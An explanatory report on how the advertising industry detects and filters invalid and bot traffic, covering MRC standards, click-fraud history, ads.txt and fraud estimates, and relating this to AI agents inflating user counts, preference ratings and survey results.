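# What ad-fraud measurement teaches about AI agents as users, raters and survey respondents

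## What is invalid traffic, and who gains from it?

Invalid traffic is the advertising industry's term for activity that does not belong in its audience counts, either because a machine produced it or because somebody produced it to inflate the count. Online advertisers want human attention, but they pay for recorded events, which a program can generate for almost nothing. For about twenty years, advertisers, websites and measurement companies have looked for ways to detect invalid traffic and argued over who should bear its cost. The people who build and regulate artificial intelligence now face a related problem. They rely on user counts, ratings of AI models' output and surveys, and in all three an AI agent (a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing or filling in forms, towards a goal) can stand in for a person.

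### Who earns money from one advertisement

Advertisers pay for most online display ads by the impression, which is one recorded delivery of an ad. An impression usually costs less than a cent, so sellers quote a price per thousand, or CPM (cost per mille). Search engines mostly charge per click instead. The advertiser pays nothing when its ad appears, but pays much more than the price of an impression, sometimes many dollars, when somebody clicks.

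Suppose a shoe company wants to reach people who read news sites. It gives its budget and instructions to a buying platform, which bids for impressions on behalf of many advertisers. When a reader opens a page, the publisher's selling platform offers the empty ad space on an exchange, a marketplace that auctions the space before the page finishes loading. (One company often runs both the selling platform and the exchange.) The shoe company's buying platform wins, the ad loads, and each firm in the chain records an impression.

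The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, tracks where the money goes from there. In the first quarter of 2026, a thousand impressions cost participating advertisers $4.42 on average, according to the ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026). Intermediaries kept 25.9% of spending, or about $1.14, leaving roughly $3.28 for the publisher. The selling platform took the largest cut, around 12% of spending, and the buying platform took 7 or 8%. The rest of their share paid for audience data and other charges on the buying side. These figures exclude agency and ad-serving fees, so the real cost to the advertiser is higher. In August, the ANA (2026) announced that the intermediaries' share had risen to 27.2% by the second quarter.

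If a bot loads the page instead of a reader, the payments stay the same. The auction runs, the publisher collects its $3.28 per thousand impressions, and every firm that charges a percentage takes its share. The shoe company has paid for a thousand ads that no person saw. A publisher that hired the bot keeps the $3.28 minus what the bot cost, while one that had nothing to do with the bot keeps the full amount. The intermediaries gain in both cases without doing anything dishonest, so they have little immediate financial reason to look hard for bots.

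Detecting invalid traffic shifts the loss from advertisers to publishers. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Google leaves invalid clicks and impressions off the advertiser's bill if it catches them before invoicing, and credits the advertiser if it catches them later. Publishers lose the revenue. That is fair enough for a publisher that hired bots, but harder on one whose real readers were mistaken for bots, since it delivered the attention and goes unpaid. Advertisers therefore gain when a filter wrongly rejects a real visit, while publishers gain when it wrongly accepts a bot.

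### A definition wider than fraud

The Media Rating Council (MRC) writes the rules in the United States. It is a non-profit that sets minimum standards for audience measurement and accredits measurement services through independent audits (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Media Rating Council*). Its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) defines invalid traffic as traffic, or related media activity, that fails to meet quality or completeness criteria or is otherwise not "legitimate traffic" that should be counted. Possible reasons include that the traffic is non-human or that somebody designed the activity to produce invalid traffic.

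The metrics in that definition include audience, impressions, clicks, engagement and "outcomes", meaning what people did after seeing the ad. They also include viewability, which is whether an ad had a chance to be seen. The rules apply to measuring content as well as advertising, and to companies that estimate internet use from a panel of recruited people. So a measurement service that seeks accreditation has to keep bots out of a website's reported audience even where no advertiser has lost money to them.

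Nor does the definition depend on anyone's bad intentions. A search engine's crawler that openly identifies itself deceives nobody, and its visits still have to come out of the count. In the other direction, humans can produce invalid traffic. Workers in a click farm, whom somebody pays to click on ads all day, are as human as any customer, and the MRC classes their clicks as invalid because the purpose is to manipulate the measurement. It makes an exception for openly disclosed reward programmes without that purpose, although it wants measurers to report such activity separately where they know of it. (The MRC also divides invalid traffic into a general kind, which routine checks can find, and a sophisticated kind, which takes advanced analysis to find.)

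### From server logs to a courtroom

The practice of filtering out robots is older than the term "invalid traffic". According to PPC Land, auditors were removing robots from server logs, the records a website keeps of every request it receives, long before automated ad buying existed. Payment per click then gave people new reasons to cheat. Google adopted it for search advertising in February 2002, and in March 2003 began paying outside websites to carry its ads. An advertiser could click on a rival's ads until the rival's daily budget ran out, and a website owner could click on the ads on their own pages and collect a share of the fee.

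In February 2005, the gift shop Lane's Gifts and Collectibles and the firm Caulfield Investigations filed suit in Arkansas against Google, Yahoo, and Time Warner with its AOL and Netscape divisions, alleging that the companies had charged for clicks that no consumer made. By March 2006 Google was close to settling for $90 million, as Boulton (2006) reported in *Gift Shop Takes Google For $90M*. The terms allowed an outside expert to examine Google's detection methods, according to ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed 'Reasonable'*. The expert was Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor of information systems at New York University. He visited Google three times, interviewed more than a dozen members of its click-quality team, and filed his findings with the court in July 2006.

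Tuzhilin's *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* remains useful mainly for explaining why invalid clicks are hard to identify. When someone double-clicks on an ad out of habit, the second click is invalid, because a person cannot change their mind about buying in a quarter of a second, but it is not fraudulent, because they meant no harm. If the second click comes ten seconds later, it may belong to a shopper who went back for another look. Whether a click is valid depends on the person's intent, but a log file records only times and addresses. Tuzhilin concluded that no definition based on intent can become a procedure that sorts every click correctly, and that the rates of click fraud in the business press were "guesstimates at best".

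A search engine can fall back on working rules, such as ignoring a second click within some fraction of a second. It cannot publish those rules in full because cheats would read them, but if it keeps them secret, advertisers cannot check their bills. Tuzhilin called this dilemma the Fundamental Problem of paying per click.

Tuzhilin found that Google started in 2002 with three filters and added none for about a year and a half. Until March 2005, it charged advertisers for both clicks of a double-click. Ending the charge for the second click reduced Google's revenue by a "noticeable" amount, and Tuzhilin wrote that he could not see why the change had taken so long. He also found that, apart from the double-click episode and one minor case, engineers set the filters without pressure from the finance or business departments.

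Tuzhilin had only indirect evidence of whether the filters worked. Google had no sample of clicks known to be valid or invalid, so nobody could calculate how many invalid clicks the filters missed or how many valid ones they threw out. Earlier filters had already caught all but 2 or 3% of the invalid clicks that one new filter could detect, and later offline checks found few more. Advertisers' complaints had risen steeply since late 2004, while refunds had stayed about level. All of this is consistent with a system that catches nearly everything, but much of it is also consistent with one in which every filter and check misses the same sophisticated attack. Tuzhilin acknowledged that the offline checks might find little because they were poor. He judged Google's efforts "reasonable" but added that the evidence would not satisfy him as a scientist. The headlines reported the first judgement,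 which was about effort and left the share of fraud that got through unknown.

The MRC issued its first dedicated standard on invalid traffic in October 2015 and overhauled it five years later (Research Live, *MRC updates invalid traffic standards*). The MRC's first draft of standards for using AI in measurement is due for public comment in early 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*).

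### When a seller of clicks gains from fraud

During the lawsuit, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, suggested that the market would deal with click fraud by itself, because advertisers would notice that some clicks were worthless and bid less. "There is a perfect economic solution," he said, "which is to let it happen." In *Click Fraud*, published in *Marketing Science* in 2009, Wilbur and Zhu worked out when this argument holds.

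Their basic model has two advertisers and one advertising slot. The higher bidder gets the slot and pays the lower bid for each click. Holding the slot for a whole period is worth V₁ to advertiser 1 and V₂ to advertiser 2. The slot gets n clicks from real customers and r fake ones. With no fraud, each advertiser bids its value per click, V₁/n or V₂/n. If advertiser 1 wins, it pays V₂/n for each of n clicks, so the search engine earns V₂.

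If there are also fake clicks, and both advertisers know how many to expect, each bids V/(n + r). The winner pays V₂/(n + r) on each of n + r clicks, so the search engine again earns V₂. For example, suppose the slot is worth $1,000 to one firm and $800 to the other, and gets 1,000 real clicks. Without fake clicks, the bids are $1.00 and $0.80, and the search engine earns $800. With 250 fake clicks, a fifth of the new total, both bids fall by a fifth, to $0.80 and $0.64. The winner pays $0.64 on each of 1,250 clicks, which is still $800. Schmidt was therefore right, assuming everybody knows r.

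In practice advertisers do not know how much fraud there will be, and the result then depends on how close the competition is. Suppose two identical advertisers each cap the number of clicks they will pay for, to protect themselves. If fraud turns out to be high, the winner hits its cap and drops out, and in the model the loser gets the slot for free for the rest of the period. Because losing is worth something, both advertisers bid less. If V is the value of the slot for the whole period and S is the share of the period for which the winner expects to hold it, winning is worth VS and losing is worth V(1 − S). The search engine's expected revenue is the difference, V(2S − 1). With S at 90%, it earns only 80% of V. In this case uncertainty about fraud reduces the search engine's revenue, so it has good reason to fight fraud.

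The result reverses when one advertiser values the slot far more than its rival does, as a hotel chain might value searches for its own name. That advertiser sets no cap, because dropping out would cost it more than the fake clicks do. Its rival knows it could cap its own losses, so it bids more than it would if it had to pay for every click. The winner pays the rival's bid for every click, real or fake, and the search engine's expected revenue is higher than if everyone had known the amount of fraud in advance. In effect, click fraud moves part of the winner's profit to the search engine. Wilbur and Zhu also found that in auctions that take into account how often people click on each ad, a search engine can gain even from fraud that everybody foresees.

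Wilbur and Zhu did not test this theory on data, and they acknowledge that advertisers in their model cannot leave a search engine whose policies they dislike. Tuzhilin's earlier argument depended on advertisers being able to leave. From figures Google showed him, he concluded that the money at stake in invalid clicks was insignificant next to what the company would lose if advertisers stopped trusting it, so honest filtering was its best long-term policy. He may well have been right about Google in 2006. But the threat of losing buyers disciplines a seller only if buyers can tell when it has failed them, and by Tuzhilin's own account of the Fundamental Problem, they mostly cannot. The charge for double-clicks lasted three years, even though that kind of invalid click was easy to describe.

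Wilbur and Zhu proposed that a neutral third party inspect the search engines' detection methods and keep them confidential. They expected little help from competition, since an advertiser that profits from each click will buy from every search engine, and all the search engines have the same reason for secrecy. Other media already had such bodies, such as the Audit Bureau of Circulations for newspapers and magazines. Google's undated help page *Industry standards for measuring clicks* describes something close to their proposal, in which an accounting firm working for the MRC audits Google's click counting. The auditors are the only outsiders to whom Google discloses its detailed filtering procedures.

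### AI agents as users, raters and respondents

The bots in this history mostly had no task to do on the pages they visited, but an AI agent may have one. An agent that carries out a task for a particular person is a delegated agent. The industry has not settled whether a delegated agent's visit represents that person, and the Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists the question among the "grey areas". There are three ways AI agents can end up in the figures that AI developers and regulators use.

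An agent acts as a user when it visits a site or operates a service. Digiday describes bots that visit publishers' sites to get information a human has requested. These visits can inflate the site's audience figures. Similarly, an agent that signs in to an AI service under its own account can inflate the number of active users, which is the provider's count of accounts or people that used the service in a stated period. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a company that publicizes its growth has no obvious reason to check for it.

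As a rater, an agent judges the output of AI models. Developers train and rank models on preference data, which are records of which output a rater preferred. A worker who earns a fee for each pair of chatbot answers compared could let an agent do the choosing. The share of comparisons that each model wins would then partly reflect the agent's choices.

An agent is a respondent when it answers a survey. Online panels are pools of people recruited to answer surveys, usually for payment. Panel members could have agents fill in a questionnaire on whether the government should regulate AI more strictly, and the percentage in favour would then include answers that no member of the public gave. Like the website owner who clicked on his own ads and the worker comparing chatbots, the panel member is paid for each recorded event, and those events have become easy to produce.

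## How does the advertising industry decide that traffic is invalid?

Companies that want accredited audience figures must filter them by a common procedure, which the Media Rating Council set out in its 2020 standard and amended in 2024. Both documents are still on the Council's *Minimum Standards for Media Rating Research* page. The procedure applies to several kinds of measurers, including ad platforms that count their own impressions and verification vendors, which advertisers and publishers pay to check whether ads reached real people in acceptable places.

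A measurer records what it can about each event and removes whatever matches a list of known bots or crosses a simple threshold. The traffic it finds this way is called general invalid traffic (GIVT). It may then analyze the rest more deeply to find bots that imitate people, and the traffic it finds at this stage is called sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT). The amount of money lost does not affect the label, so a clumsy bot that costs an advertiser thousands of dollars still counts as GIVT.

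### What a measurer records

When the shoe company's ad loads on a news site, a tag (a short piece of code delivered with the ad) sends the measurer a record. The MRC lists about two dozen fields that the record should include where possible. The most useful for filtering are the time, the IP address (the number of the internet connection behind the request) and the user agent (a line of text with the browser's name, version and operating system). A cookie or device identifier lets the measurer recognise a returning browser. Other fields identify the page, the publisher, the campaign and the site the visitor came from.

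Many records lack some of these fields. The MRC strongly discourages advertisers from buying traffic that lacks several of them, since a fraudster has good reason to leave them blank. But fields are also missing for some honest visitors, whose browsers withhold the information or whose countries' privacy laws restrict it. A measurer is therefore not allowed to call an impression invalid merely because a field is empty.

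### Lists and thresholds

The simplest filter checks the user agent. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a US trade body, and the British auditor ABC maintain a list of valid browsers and a list of known bots. Under the instructions from IAB (2019), a user agent that matches nothing on the browser list counts as a bot. One that passes is then checked against the bot list, and if it matches an entry there, it counts as a bot unless it also matches an exception. For example, the entry "obot" catches any program with "robot" in its name. It would also catch browsers branded by the company US Robotics, so it has an exception for "robotics".

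The IAB updates the lists every month and recommends that measurers first test each new version on a sample of their own traffic, because a careless entry could remove real visitors from the count. A board that includes members from Google, the ad-technology firm Criteo and the publisher Hearst approves the changes. Subscriptions start at £3,474 a year, according to ABC UK's *Ensure your data's clean with the IAB/ABC International Spiders & Bots List*.

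This filter catches bots that identify themselves and bots whose makers didn't bother to disguise the user agent. It misses bots that send the same user agent as an ordinary browser, which any program can do. Even when the filter finds a match, the ad may still load. Adalytics, a company that investigates ad delivery, found that video ads had gone to bots that identified themselves and ran in Google's own data centres.

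Another filter uses the IP address. People mostly browse from homes, offices and phones, so a visit from a rented server in a data centre is suspicious. The MRC requires measurers to filter invalid traffic from the three largest hosting companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to find smaller data centres by other means. Measurers have to make exceptions here too, because some employers route their staff's browsing through data centres. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body that certifies advertising companies, avoids this problem by keeping a shared list of only those addresses that nobody expects people to browse from. AdExchanger's *Google Lends Its Data Center Block List To Industry Anti-Fraud Effort* reported that the list began as a pilot to which Google contributed its own list. TAG (2025) counted more than 104 million high-risk addresses in 2024.

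Some checks concern the ad itself. Nobody could have seen an ad that measures one pixel by one pixel, or an ad on a page that the browser loaded in advance but the user never opened.

Measurers also set thresholds on activity. The MRC tells them to look at the speed and repetition of events, the intervals between them, and outliers. Suppose one cookie requests a new page every four seconds for nine hours. No single request looks odd, but together they make 8,100 pages, and a measurer with a limit of, say, 1,000 pages a day would drop them. A lower limit catches more bots but also excludes more heavy readers. The MRC leaves the choice of limit to each measurer, which has to keep the evidence for a rule until a year after changing or retiring it.

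Every accredited measurer must apply these routine filters. The MRC wants them to give similar results across measurers, so that buyers and sellers who use different ones have fewer disputes. A measurer can use its own lists instead of the industry's if it proves to the auditors that they work at least as well. In its 2026 guidance, the MRC said that the growth of AI crawlers is making even this routine traffic more complex.

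### Traffic that imitates people

None of the lists will catch malware that opens web pages in a hidden window on a home computer, because the IP address belongs to a household, the browser is genuine, and the cookie has a plausible history. The MRC's examples of SIVT also include click farms, stacks of ads in which only the top one is visible, and clickjacking, where a page tricks visitors into clicking on an ad they cannot see.

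Malware is difficult to handle because the computer's owner uses the machine too. The measurer has to remove the malware's page views and try to credit the publisher for the owner's. If the two are hard to separate, the MRC lets the measurer adopt a rule that keeps or drops all of the machine's activity depending on how much of it is invalid, if the measurer has evidence for the rule.

The MRC leaves the detection methods to the measurers and describes them only in outline. Measurers combine many pieces of evidence, often from more than one campaign. They can set traps, such as a link invisible on the screen, which only a program would follow. Many use machine learning, and the MRC requires them to train and evaluate their models on separate data. It also wants trained reviewers to examine the kinds of traffic on which a model is known to be weak, and measurers to update the model with the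 results at least several times a year. Reviewers can correct some of a model's mistakes, but they mostly work from the same sort of records as the model. Like Google's engineers in Tuzhilin's day, they seldom have a sample in which they know for certain which traffic came from people.

Many measurers do not have to look for SIVT. The MRC requires it only of those that break audiences down by demographic group or behaviour, including those that credit ads with later sales, and "strongly" encourages it for the others. An accredited count of impressions may therefore have had only the routine filtering, so buyers have to check. A vendor can get separate accreditation for detecting SIVT, but must then cover every applicable category. Routine filters can also come to catch traffic that was once SIVT, because a vendor that traces such traffic to a particular data centre is supposed to report the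 source for the shared lists.

### Why sophisticated traffic often comes out later

Measurers remove known GIVT from the billable count as soon as they find it. This reveals very little about their detection methods, since anyone can subscribe to the bot list and declared bots identify themselves.

Vendors often wait to reject SIVT, partly because the analysis takes time and some patterns show up only across several campaigns. They also wait because a quick rejection helps the fraudster. Suppose a fraudster sends 1,000 bots that move the mouse and 1,000 that do not. If a vendor blocks ads in real time, the fraudster sees within seconds which group still receives them, and after a few more such tests knows how to get through. If all 2,000 bots receive ads and the vendor subtracts the invalid impressions afterwards, the fraudster learns much less, especially because the MRC has measurers report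 SIVT as a total for the whole campaign.

The MRC allows blocking but does not require it, and a vendor that blocks must also analyse the traffic afterwards. The vendor must disclose how much it blocked if the amount is material, because those impressions may otherwise not appear in any count. As a compromise, a vendor can mark a request as invalid in advance, let the ad load anyway and remove the impression later. The fraudster cannot tell that the request was marked, but the ad still goes to a bot and somebody has to correct the advertiser's bill.

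The need for secrecy also limits what honest customers can learn, which is Tuzhilin's Fundamental Problem again. The MRC deals with this by varying the detail each group gets. Customers get a general description of the methods, including how far the vendor relies on machine learning, while auditors can examine the methods themselves. A customer who wants to reconcile a disputed count can ask for records of individual events. If the vendor thinks these would reveal too much, the MRC encourages it to let the customer inspect them in person. A vendor that withholds information needs evidence that disclosing it would be risky.

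A fraudster can also sign up as a customer and use the vendor's reports to test bots, so the MRC requires vendors to vet their clients. Vendors should ask whether a prospective client's business would work without a lot of invalid traffic, and be wary of one that keeps requesting trials without signing a contract. They can give new clients less detailed figures at first, and can compare the number of tagged impressions with the ad server's total to see whether a client is submitting only some of its traffic selectively.

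### Impressions that nobody can judge

Sometimes the tag does not load or returns too little information, and a fraudster may arrange for this to happen. The MRC therefore requires measurers to report a decision rate, which is the share of measured events for which there was enough information to judge whether they were valid:

decision rate = impressions with enough information to judge ÷ all impressions intended for measurement

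In the MRC's example, an ad appears 100 times. The measurer receives full information about 80 of these impressions, partial but sufficient information about 5, insufficient information about another 5, and none about the last 10. It can judge 85 of the 100, so its decision rate is 85%. It must report the other 15 as unknown and leave them out of its rate of invalid traffic.

Suppose the measurer finds that 17 of the 85 are invalid, a rate of 20%. If it had counted the 15 unknown impressions as valid, it would have reported 17%. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 17%, if every unknown impression was valid, to 32%, if none was. The range is wider still if the measurer misjudged any of the 85. The rule also prevents a bot from being counted as valid simply because it disabled the tag.

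Privacy protection makes a low decision rate harder to interpret. Browsers increasingly hide IP addresses and shorten user agents, which can make an honest publisher's traffic look evasive or give a fraudster an excuse for missing data. *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024), which amended the standard, told measurers to break the decision rate down by source and reason, and to show separately how much traffic is unknown because of privacy restrictions. Measurers that look for SIVT should also try to tell real privacy protection from evasion. If they have evidence of evasion, they should count the traffic as invalid instead of unknown.

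### Gross counts, net counts and the 5% threshold

A campaign report has to show the count before and after filtering. Suppose a campaign has 1,000,000 impressions, from which routine filters remove 60,000 and deeper analysis removes another 40,000. The "gross" figure is 1,000,000, the "net" figure 940,000 and the "total net" figure 900,000. A buyer who saw only the total net figure could not tell how much traffic had been filtered out. If two measurers disagree about the total net figure, they can see whether the disagreement began with the routine filters, where their results should be close, or with the deeper analysis, where they may well differ.

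The MRC does not let measurers call even the total net figure "human". The filters miss some bots, and none of them confirms that a person was in front of the screen.

The MRC generally treats an error as material once it reaches 5% of the reported activity, whether the measurer counted bots or excluded people. Measurers must tell buyers and sellers about problems above this level. The threshold keeps them from reopening bills over small errors, but at the average price of $4.42 per thousand impressions that the ANA reported, 5% of a billion-impression campaign costs $221,000. The MRC lets auditors and measurers agree on a lower threshold for very large campaigns. A more basic limitation is that measurers can apply the threshold only to errors they know about, which leaves out any bots they failed to detect.

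### Why measurers should not check only a sample

The MRC prefers measurers to judge every impression, even though this is expensive and a good random sample could estimate the rate of invalid traffic quite accurately. If 10% of impressions are invalid, a random sample of 10,000 has a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. But an estimated rate does not identify which of the unchecked impressions to remove. Fraudsters can also exploit sampling. If a vendor checks every tenth impression, someone who discovers the pattern can send bots through the other nine.

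The MRC still permits sampling if a vendor can show that it works as well as checking everything and is as hard to reverse-engineer. The vendor must then disclose the method, publish standard errors and reflect the sampling in its decision rate.

### Independence, appeals and corrections

The MRC requires the kind of independence from the business side that Tuzhilin looked for at Google. Each measurer must have a traffic-quality office that is separate from sales, data collection, processing and reporting, and its head must be senior enough to change company policy. Without that separation, a salesperson might press for a less strict filter to please an important publisher. Staff may not profit from invalid traffic. The company may buy suspicious traffic for research if it removes all of it from the bills and reported figures.

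Publishers can appeal, because a mistaken verdict costs them revenue. The MRC expects the parties to settle most disputes informally, preferably during the first fifth of a campaign. If they cannot, a buyer or seller can file a formal request with its own figures, and the MRC suggests 30 days for an answer. After that, the parties can take the dispute to the MRC, but its opinion does not bind them. Under the secrecy rules, the vendor can withhold details from an appellant if they might help somebody evade the filter. The procedure is open to publishers, ad networks and exchanges, but not to an individual reader whose browser a filter has mistaken for a bot.

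The measurer can also initiate corrections. When it discovers a new kind of bot, it has to check whether the bot materially distorted figures it has already reported, provided it still has suitable data. The MRC wants it to consider the full length of a long campaign, but does not generally require it to look back more than 14 days from the discovery date. That is the day the measurer has worked out everything it needs for the new filter, which may be well after it first became suspicious. If a bot has been running for six months, most of the affected reports may therefore stay uncorrected.

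### Who audits the measurers

Independent accountants audit each accredited measurer every year at the measurer's expense, according to the Media Rating Council's *Audit and Accreditation Process*. AdExchanger reported that one audit can take thousands of hours and cost tens of thousands of dollars. MediaPost's *Measurement Quality Through Accreditation* describes the sequence. Newcomers to digital measurement first go through a "gap analysis", which lets them fix shortcomings before the audit. The accountants then test the measurer's controls and data, and the measurer responds to a draft report.

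A committee of MRC members reviews the accountants' report and votes on accreditation, and then the board of directors votes. Every member has a seat on the board, which has around 170 seats, and companies that only supply measurement cannot join, according to Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?*. This keeps vendors from voting on themselves or their rivals. But many committee members may be clients of the company under review, as MediaPost notes. Clients want accurate figures, but they also use the company's existing figures to buy and sell advertising. George Ivie, the MRC's chief executive, told an online seminar that there is little willingness to remove accreditation because it "has the potential of destabilizing trading", AdExchanger reported.

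The full audit reports are confidential to the MRC's members, the accountants and the audited vendor. Other customers see the seal and the disclosures that the MRC requires, so they know that the vendor passed but may not know by how much.

### Checking the seller as well as the visitor

A fraudster can lie about the website instead of the visitor. Suppose a junk site offers its ad space on an exchange under the name of a famous newspaper. The site's visitors may be real, but an advertiser pays the newspaper's price for space on the junk site. By 2017, well-known sites appeared to have more ad space for sale than anyone could explain, according to slides from IAB (2017).

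That May, the IAB's technical arm launched ads.txt, which IAB Tech Lab (2017) presented as a way to stop the sale of counterfeit impressions. The publisher puts a public text file on its website, with one line for each authorised seller. Each line gives the exchange's domain, the seller's account number there, and the word DIRECT if the publisher controls the account or RESELLER if it doesn't. The line can also include an identifier from a certifying body such as TAG (Google, *Declare authorized sellers*). Exchanges and buyers can collect the files automatically. If someone offers the newspaper's space through account 4471 and the newspaper's file has no line for that account, the buyer can refuse the offer.

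Unlike bot detection, ads.txt works even though anyone can read it. A fraudster can see which accounts are authorised but cannot add another without control of the newspaper's website. But the file contains nothing about visitors, so a bot on the newspaper's real site passes the check. A junk site that sells ads under its own name also passes.

The system also depends on publishers posting the file. TAG gave them a reason to do so in January 2018, when it made ads.txt a condition for publishers that want its Certified Against Fraud seal, according to Advanced Television's *New TAG compliance guidelines require Ads.txt* (2018). TAG reports that 157 companies of all kinds held the seal at the end of 2024.

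In the 2024 memo, Ivie and colleagues extended the checks on sellers. They told vendors that look for SIVT to compare the site named in the offer with the site where the ad appeared, if the vendors receive reliable information about the offer. An unexplained mismatch, such as two quite different sites, counts as SIVT.

They also addressed "made-for-advertising" sites, which have little content and many ads, and often buy their visitors. A vendor that judges impressions one by one removes the bots it finds on such a site and leaves the rest, because the site alone does not make a real visit invalid. The memo therefore requires these vendors to report the percentage of invalid traffic for each site or app, together with the decision rate. A buyer who sees that 70% of a site's judged impressions were invalid may avoid the site altogether, even though the other 30% passed. Ron Pinelli, the MRC's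 senior vice president, explained in MediaPost's *MRC Releases Invalid Traffic Update, Includes Property-Level Reporting* that the MRC leaves that decision to buyers and takes no position on the quality of the content.

Figures for single sites could help fraudsters too. Someone could send a few dozen bots to an otherwise empty site and read in the report how many the vendor had caught. Ivie and colleagues therefore had vendors set a minimum amount of activity and withhold figures for sites below it.

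## How well has bot detection in advertising worked?

Detection catches many bots, but the industry has no agreed figure for how many it misses. Estimates of the money lost differ several-fold even for the same year. For 2019, White Ops and the ANA's *2018-2019 Bot Baseline* (2019) projected worldwide losses of $5.8 billion, while the market-research firm Juniper Research forecast $42 billion. The World Federation of Advertisers' *Compendium Of Ad Fraud Knowledge* found published estimates of exposure to fraud ranging from 2% to 90%, and concluded that no widely available method could establish the true rate.

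The estimates count different things, cover different advertisers, and mostly come from companies with a commercial interest, such as White Ops (now HUMAN Security), which sells bot detection. A few researchers have instead studied how detectors classify visitors known to be bots.

### The Bot Baseline studies

For the first study, 36 large advertisers in the ANA put White Ops' detection code on 181 campaigns in August and September 2014. The code examined 5.5 billion impressions on nearly three million websites. Bots received 11% of the display ads and 23% of the video ads, according to White Ops and the ANA's *The Bot Baseline* (2014). White Ops estimated losses for 2015 by applying these rates to worldwide spending of $40 billion on display ads and $8.3 billion on video ads. This gave losses of $4.4 billion on display and $1.9 billion on video, for a total of $6.3 billion.

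This assumes that advertisers worldwide buy the same mix of traffic as 36 big American ones. The participants also chose which of their traffic to measure, and some agencies and publishers refused to allow the code. White Ops thought its rates were probably too low, partly because the study was public knowledge and bot operators could reduce their activity during it. But the rate hardly changed when White Ops repeated the study unannounced in 2015, so the publicity may not have mattered much.

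Bot rates varied widely around the averages. For one advertiser, they ranged from 3% to 33% across placements. A placement with a well-known lifestyle publisher delivered almost 4,000 video ads, 98% of them to bots. Of the visitors that publishers bought from outside suppliers, 52% were bots. About two thirds of bot traffic came from home internet connections.

A bot rate also leaves out other kinds of fraud. In one campaign of nearly 90 million video ads, humans accounted for 7% of impressions, bots for 29%, and adware for the other 64%. This software kept playing video ads on real people's computers, mostly out of sight.

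White Ops and the ANA published three more editions:

| Data collected | Advertisers | Bots in display | Bots in video | Projected worldwide loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 36 | 11% | 23% | $6.3 billion (2015) |
| 2015 | 49 | 11% | 23% | $7.2 billion (2016) |
| 2016–17 | 49 | 9% (desktop) | 22% (desktop) | $6.5 billion (2017) |
| 2018 | 50 | 8% (desktop) | 14% (desktop) | $5.8 billion (2019) |

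White Ops and the ANA's *2015 Bot Baseline* (2016) raised the estimated loss to $7.2 billion because it assumed that digital ad spending would grow by 15%, not because the bot rate had risen. It also compared 28 advertisers that had taken part in both 2014 and 2015. The bot rate fell at every company that had been above 10% in 2014 and rose at all 11 that had been below 5%. White Ops took this as a sign that advertisers need constant vigilance. Chance would also produce this pattern, because an advertiser whose rate is unusually high or low over two months will tend to be closer to average the next time it is measured.

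The third edition's estimate of losses varied by a factor of about nine, depending on which advertisers were treated as typical. Its headline figure, meant to represent the general market, was $6.5 billion. The loss would have been $3.3 billion if all advertisers had done as well as the participants, and $700 million if they had done as well as the best fifth of participants (ANA, 2017).

For the fourth edition, White Ops counted only sophisticated bots whose impressions advertisers had paid for. It put attempted fraud at 20 to 35% of all impressions, and said that losses would have reached at least $14 billion without the industry's filters and refunds. The $5.8 billion figure also leaves out search, social media and the large closed platforms, which limit outside measurement. Fewer than half of the ads that White Ops observed could run its full test.

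The fall in desktop video from 23% to 14% is the best evidence in the series that the industry's controls helped. White Ops gave some of the credit to ads.txt, the public list of a publisher's authorised sellers. Websites without ads.txt authorisation had 2.2 times as much sophisticated invalid traffic as those with it, although publishers that post the file may also be more careful in other ways. Bot traffic had also become harder to buy and more expensive after police acted against some botnets (networks of infected computers controlled by one operator) and the companies selling bot traffic came under pressure.

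But the choice of participants could explain some of the fall. Twenty-six of the 50 had taken part before, and 90% of the group used accredited fraud detection, so they were probably more careful than the average advertiser. Bots may also have become better at avoiding White Ops' test. White Ops had found suppliers that sorted bot traffic by which verification companies' filters it could pass. These suppliers charged the most for visits from freshly infected computers. Once detectors began to recognise a computer, the suppliers sold its visits to buyers who checked less.

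### Under 1% or 22%?

More recent figures are even further apart. PPC Land (2026) reported that DoubleVerify, one of the largest verification vendors, found fraud in 0.6% of the impressions it measured in protected campaigns in 2025, and in 2.8% of those in unprotected campaigns. Protected campaigns use DoubleVerify's safeguards before or after an ad is bought. Juniper Research (2023) estimated that fraud would take $84.2 billion in 2023, or 22% of digital ad spending, which MediaPost (2023) gives as $382 billion.

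As a rough comparison, 0.6% of $382 billion is $2.3 billion. Even DoubleVerify's rate for unprotected campaigns would give $10.7 billion, about an eighth of Juniper's figure. The years differ, and a share of impressions isn't the same as a share of money, but neither difference explains a gap this large.

Part of the explanation is that DoubleVerify calculates its rate only from the ads that remain after filtering. Suppose a campaign could buy 1,000,000 impressions, of which 100,000 would go to bots. DoubleVerify's filter blocks 70,000 of the bot impressions before the campaign buys them, so the campaign buys 930,000 impressions, including 30,000 that go to bots. A check after delivery finds 5,600 of those 30,000. The reported rate is then 0.6% (5,600 out of 930,000), although bots made up 10% of the impressions on offer and 3.2% of those the campaign bought.

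DoubleVerify says its figures may understate its protection because they leave out violations it prevented before purchase. But they also leave out the 24,400 bots in the example that got past both checks. If both checks miss the same kinds of bots, the reported rate will stay low however many of those bots there are.

The comparison between 0.6% and 2.8% doesn't come from an experiment either, and some of the difference would probably remain if advertisers switched the protection off, because those that pay for it may also choose better websites and avoid the cheapest traffic. The rate covers fraud and sophisticated invalid traffic, but not bots that identify themselves. DoubleVerify's laboratory found that AI bots made 15% of the clicks in the unprotected campaigns it studied. It classes these clicks as general invalid traffic, so an advertiser could have a low fraud rate and still get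 badly distorted click figures.

Juniper's figures are forecasts for the whole market, including mobile and in-app advertising. It expected losses to fraud to grow by 105% between 2023 and 2028, but it also expected spending to nearly double, from $382 billion to $747 billion, so the share lost would rise only from 22% to 23%. In 2019 Juniper had predicted a loss of $100 billion for 2023, about a fifth more than it later estimated.

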